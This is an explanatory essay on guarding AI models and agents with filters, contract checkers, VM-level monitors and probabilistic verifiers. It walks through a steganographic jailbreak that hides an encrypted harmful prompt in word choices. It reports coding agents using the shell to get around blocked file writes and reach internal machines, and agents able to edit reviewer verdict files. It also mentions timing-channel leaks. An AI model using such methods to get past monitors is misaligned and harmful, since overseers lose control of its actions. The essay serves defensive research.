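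The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that anyone can solve with a set amount of work but that extra computers can't speed up. One such puzzle is repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each step needs the result of the previous one.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The answer depends only on the remainder when 1,024 is divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If the primes have hundreds of digits and the puzzle requires billions of squarings, the person who made it can still find the answer almost at once, while everyone else has to do the squarings.

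The attack in the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful prompt with its solution. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted prompt look like a string of random bits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt. It would normally choose among likely next words at random, but the attacker uses the bits to make the choices. If "please" and "kindly" are equally likely, a 0 might select the first and a 1 the second.
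3. The target model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the harmful prompt.
4. The target model answers the harmful prompt.

The filter cannot distinguish these word choices from the random ones in an innocent prompt. Detecting the message requires solving the puzzle, which takes longer than the filter runs.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the target model is contrived. Nobody trains chat models to recover random bits from word choices and then square numbers billions of times. The theorem shows that no method can produce a reliable small filter for every model, but it doesn't show that a small filter must fail on any model now in use. They argue that such results can still be early warnings, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed artificial until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. A milder form of the gap doesn't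 depend on the theorem's cryptography. If a model can read a cipher that its filter can't, users can write harmful requests in that cipher.

The filter can fail even when it has far more time than the model, as long as its running time grows only polynomially. This happens if the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker can use. A filter that rewords every prompt to scramble the hidden bits also fails if the message survives the permitted changes, as a robust watermark would, though fully provable watermarks don't exist yet.

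The variant for filters that read the model's answers is harder to apply. The filter can use more computing time than the model, but an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden message that no efficient filter can find. The harm would occur only if something in the outside world extracted that message.

The theorem doesn't cover a probe on the model's activations. Once the target model has decrypted the harmful prompt, its activations presumably represent the prompt in some form, and a probe in the right place might detect it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't provide safety on their own. This is an argument for putting the component inside the model, but they don't show that a small one would succeed there. A gate after layer 16 would miss whatever the model works out in layers 17 to 32, unless the result reached the gate at a later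 token.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues don't rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that ETH is false, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. Refuting ETH doesn't provide a way to skip steps in repeated squaring. It also doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which would break the variants with secret or public keys.

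An older weakness of repeated squaring is that anyone who can factor the large number gets the shortcut, and a large quantum computer could factor it. Cryptographers have therefore built newer puzzles on a version of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain small random mistakes. Researchers had expected LWE to resist quantum computers, but confidence in some forms of it has weakened. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a method, found by an internal Claude model, that solves a structured form of LWE faster than expected on a quantum computer. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) reports that a group of cryptographers calls the method "galactic", meaning it would take an impractical amount of computation at the sizes now in use.

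Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive another attack on structured forms. Its running time grows more slowly than exponentially if a theorem from the recent work on the exponential time hypothesis holds, but it isn't practical either. Neither attack shows that time-lock puzzles are impossible, so the assumption still stands, though it has somewhat less support than in 2025.

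One special case needs no assumption. If the model and the attacker share a secret random string as long as the harmful prompt, the attacker can use it once to encrypt the prompt perfectly, and no prompt filter, however powerful, could then detect the prompt.

### Checking actions against written rules

A checker outside the model can avoid the problem of hidden meanings by enforcing rules about actions without interpreting them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) develops such rules for AI agents that look for security flaws, which must attack some systems and leave all others alone. In the paper's example, a client hires a firm to test its website. The agent may contact only subdomains of example.com, and it may fetch pages but not submit data, access local files or start programs. It may make at most 10,000 requests and may report only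 to the firm's own dashboard.

The checker turns each attempted action into a record of its type, target and cost, along with any data it is declared to send. It then allows the action only if

- the target is within the agreed scope,
- the contract allows this type of action,
- the contract doesn't separately forbid it,
- the total cost so far, including this action, is within the budget, and
- the declared data goes only to approved recipients.

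If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, the checker blocks the next request because that address is out of scope. If hidden instructions on a page lead the agent to try to send all findings to evil.com, the checker blocks that request too, regardless of what caused it.

The soundness theorem states that for every finite sequence P of attempted actions,

Run(P) satisfies the contract

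where Run(P) is the sequence of actions that the checker let through. The proof goes one action at a time. An empty history satisfies the contract. If the history so far satisfies it and the checker refuses the next action, the history stays the same. If the checker allows the action, the action has passed all five tests, so the longer history satisfies the contract too. David and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

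The theorem holds for any model, whatever its size, even one that is hijacked or hostile. A small program can therefore control a much larger model without understanding it, if people can state the limits as rules of this kind.

The guarantee holds only if every real effect appears as a correct record and that record reaches the checker before the effect happens. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption, and Lean can't check it because it depends on how engineers install the system. For example, a checker inside the operating system can detect that the agent is contacting a website, but encryption hides whether the agent is fetching a page or submitting data. To enforce a rule that treats those two actions differently, the checker has to act before the traffic is encrypted.

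The guarantee also covers only what the records contain. In the example, they include the site but not the page, so the checker can't distinguish a request for a list of users from a request for the administrator's page. If the site deleted an account whenever someone opened a certain address, the checker would allow the agent to open it. The theorem doesn't cover the text inside permitted messages or the timing of requests, so an agent could leak a password through the pauses between harmless requests. The checker gives two runs with the same records the same verdict, even if the model was pursuing a harmful goal in only one of them.

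### Three coding agents

Real products can easily fail to intercept some actions, as tests in October 2026 show. *Ring-0 by Default* describes these tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let a language model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. All three ran the same model, so the differences between them came from the surrounding software, including the instructions and tools it gave the model.

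The researchers found that the checks were in individual tools. Even in Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could still write there. A model could therefore get around the check without being hostile, just by trying another tool. When a real model had to write a file outside the folder, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

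Network access had a similar gap. The page-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but shell commands could reach an internal machine in all three products. The model reached it in all five runs in Codex CLI and one of five in Gemini CLI. It never tried in Claude Code, so those runs didn't test the software's protection. In their most permissive modes, all three products also let the agent edit its own settings file, although the researchers didn't check whether the edits took effect.

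Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a language model review actions. Both reviewers blocked the action every time the researchers fed them garbled replies, errors and dropped connections. They also approved nearly all harmless actions, 30 of 30 in Codex CLI and 14 of 15 in Claude Code. But Claude Code's one refusal came with a message that the agent could try another tool, and Codex CLI stored its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could change. The researchers didn't try to trick either reviewer into approving something harmful. With five runs per setting, even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%, so the experiments are better evidence that these gaps exist than of how often they matter.

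A check at the edge of a virtual machine can catch actions that checks on individual tools would miss. In *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), the whole agent runs inside such a machine and has to use a file operation or a network request to affect anything outside it. At that point, a tool call looks the same as a script the agent wrote itself. If the machine has no other exits, every effect goes through the monitor before it becomes irreversible, even when the agent is hostile. The checks add about 2 milliseconds to a file operation and about 1 millisecond to a network request.

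### When the rules run out

A monitor that controls every exit still has to judge which actions to allow. Hempel and colleagues describe a setup guide with instructions for an agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. This hook steals the developer's private key, but many projects use hooks for good reasons, so a rule against them would obstruct ordinary work.

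KAIROS holds actions that its rules can't settle, while the agent continues on a private copy of the files in which the hook appears to be installed. When the hook later runs and tries to send out the key, the rules forbid the transfer, and a language model acting as judge discards the hook based on this evidence. Delay makes judging easier because the judge can use an action's results instead of having to predict them. Some actions can't be delayed, such as a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

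On AgentDojo, a test in which documents and messages contain hidden instructions, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed roughly 83 to 85% of ordinary tasks both with and without KAIROS. When the researchers removed the judge, a language model, and had the monitor refuse everything the rules couldn't settle, attacks succeeded about as often as with the judge, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. On this test, the small, readable part of the system was therefore enough for security, and the judge accounted for about half of the ordinary tasks completed.

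The judge is far too large to audit, and it reads text that attackers may have written. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it decide only on actions that the rules leave open. The good results also depend on the agent not disguising data to hide its origin. If the agent does disguise data, the monitor still controls every exit but may release the wrong things. The system doesn't cover harm done by the text of a reply, so it wouldn't stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

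Rules can also rely on small classifiers, and then the mistakes add up. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider an agent that wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that the messages refer to a confidential client at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. If the checker compares each figure separately with a threshold of 0.5, it allows the action. But the chance that at least one message refers to the client depends on how the two are related:

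| Relation between the messages | Chance that at least one refers to the client |
|---|---|
| The second does so only if the first does | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.59 |
| Never both | 0.70 |

Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the highest chance consistent with what is known, 0.70 here, and block the action. Calculating this exactly quickly becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, so they use an approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it. This caution can block actions unnecessarily. If each of 50 messages has a 2% chance of being confidential, the worst-case chance that at least one is confidential is 100%, compared with 64% if they are independent.

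The bound is valid only if the classifier's error rates are accurate. Engineers measure those rates on test data, and the method assumes that attackers can't change them. A prompt like the ones in the proof by Ball and colleagues would violate that assumption, because an attacker chooses it to make the classifier fail.

### Should the guard be inside or outside?

*Ring-0 by Default* argues that a guard must be outside the model, while Ball and colleagues argue that a guard outside lacks the model's judgement. These positions are compatible because "outside" refers to control in the first and to information in the second. A rule in the prompt can be overridden by an attacker's text, whereas a filter that sees only prompts and answers may be unable to tell what the model has understood.

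A probe connected to separate release software partly satisfies both, because the model can't alter the software and the verdict comes from the model's own activations. The probe uses the model's understanding without requiring a second model, but it also shares the model's blind spots.

The alternative is a separate guard that understands as much as the model, but it would be as hard to audit as the model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed guarding AI agents with an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They accept that it would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all. One possible answer is that a guard only has to say yes or no, which gives it fewer ways to do harm, and that two different models may not make the same mistakes.

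For some decisions, designers can avoid the dilemma by replacing a judgement with a fact that a small program can look up. Whether deleting a backup is harmful depends on the circumstances, but a program can refuse the command unless it finds another intact copy. It can likewise refuse a payment unless a person has approved the recipient's account. A program has no such fact to look up for a chemistry question, because the harm depends on what the answer would enable the reader to do. To judge that, a component needs either extensive knowledge of its own or access to the knowledge in the model it guards.
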